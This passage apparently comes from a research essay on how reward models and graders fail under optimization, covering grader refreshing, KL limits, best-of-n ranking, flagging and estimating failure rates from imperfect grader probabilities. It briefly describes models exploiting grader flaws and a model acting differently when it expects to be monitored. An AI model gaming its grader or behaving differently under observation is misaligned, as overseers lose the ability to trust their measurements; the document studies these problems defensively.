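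Aouad and colleagues' limit supports the same conclusion. They describe $p$ as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between questions. With 300,000 comparisons, lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.00001 cuts the limit by about 60%. This result is probably too pessimistic for real graders, because their model treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to the quality of the others, while a real grader can learn something about a new answer from similar ones.

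### Refreshing the grader, limiting optimization and ranking

Developers can collect new comparisons of the model's current answers and retrain the grader before the errors grow large. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new grader each time, would raise the final true score by $\beta d \ln k$. They assumed, without testing it, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. On hard tasks, collecting new comparisons is limited by the same shortage of people who can judge the answers. New labels on easy tasks would correct only the exploits that also appear there.

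Developers can also limit the optimization. Aouad and colleagues' result implies that the allowed KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This limit gives up some improvement in return for safety, and it does not improve the grader. When Gao and colleagues penalized KL divergence during training, the effect was the same as stopping early. They also caution that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, since a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

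A third option is to use the grader only to rank a few answers or to flag suspicious ones. If the flaw occurs once in 1,000 answers, picking the best of 16 selects a flawed answer only 1.6% of the time. Sun and colleagues' reranking is safer still, because one overrated solution rarely outweighs the summed scores of the others.

Flagging puts no pressure on the model unless someone trains it on the flags. But if developers keep adjusting the training until the flags disappear, they may be selecting for failures that the grader misses. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor in a deployed system as a kind of grader, so a model that has learned to follow graders might behave differently when it expects to be monitored.

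### Estimating how common a failure is

An overseer can tolerate errors as the astronomers do when estimating a total or an average from a fixed set of answers. Kunz and colleagues suggest using BEAMS for any estimate from contaminated data, and the frequency of a failure is one such estimate.

Suppose a grader reads 10,100 transcripts from a finished model. It gives 10,000 of them a 1% chance of containing a failure and the other 100 a 60% chance. If the probabilities are right and the cases are independent, the expected number of failures is 100 + 60 = 160, with a standard error of 11. The overseer knows the total to within about 7% without knowing which transcripts contain the failures. This is precise enough to show whether a new version of the model fails half as often.

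The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the low probabilities. If the 1% should have been 2%, the expected number is 260. The Dark Energy Survey had a similar difficulty. Its fit included a correction factor for the classifier's probabilities, which should equal 1 if the probabilities are accurate, but the fitted values for three versions of the classifier were 0.26, 1.18 and 4.11. The sample contained too few contaminants to determine the factor well. An overseer could check the low probabilities by auditing a random 2,000 of the transcripts rated at 1%. If the true rate is 2%, the audit would find about 40 failures instead of the expected 20, as long as the auditors can recognise them.

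The grader that counts failures must also be one the model has not trained against. Otherwise, the model's remaining failures will tend to be ones that the grader scores as safe. Developers can therefore keep a separate grader for measurement. Using it to compare two finished models does little harm, but using it to choose the best of several hundred training runs would also optimize against it.
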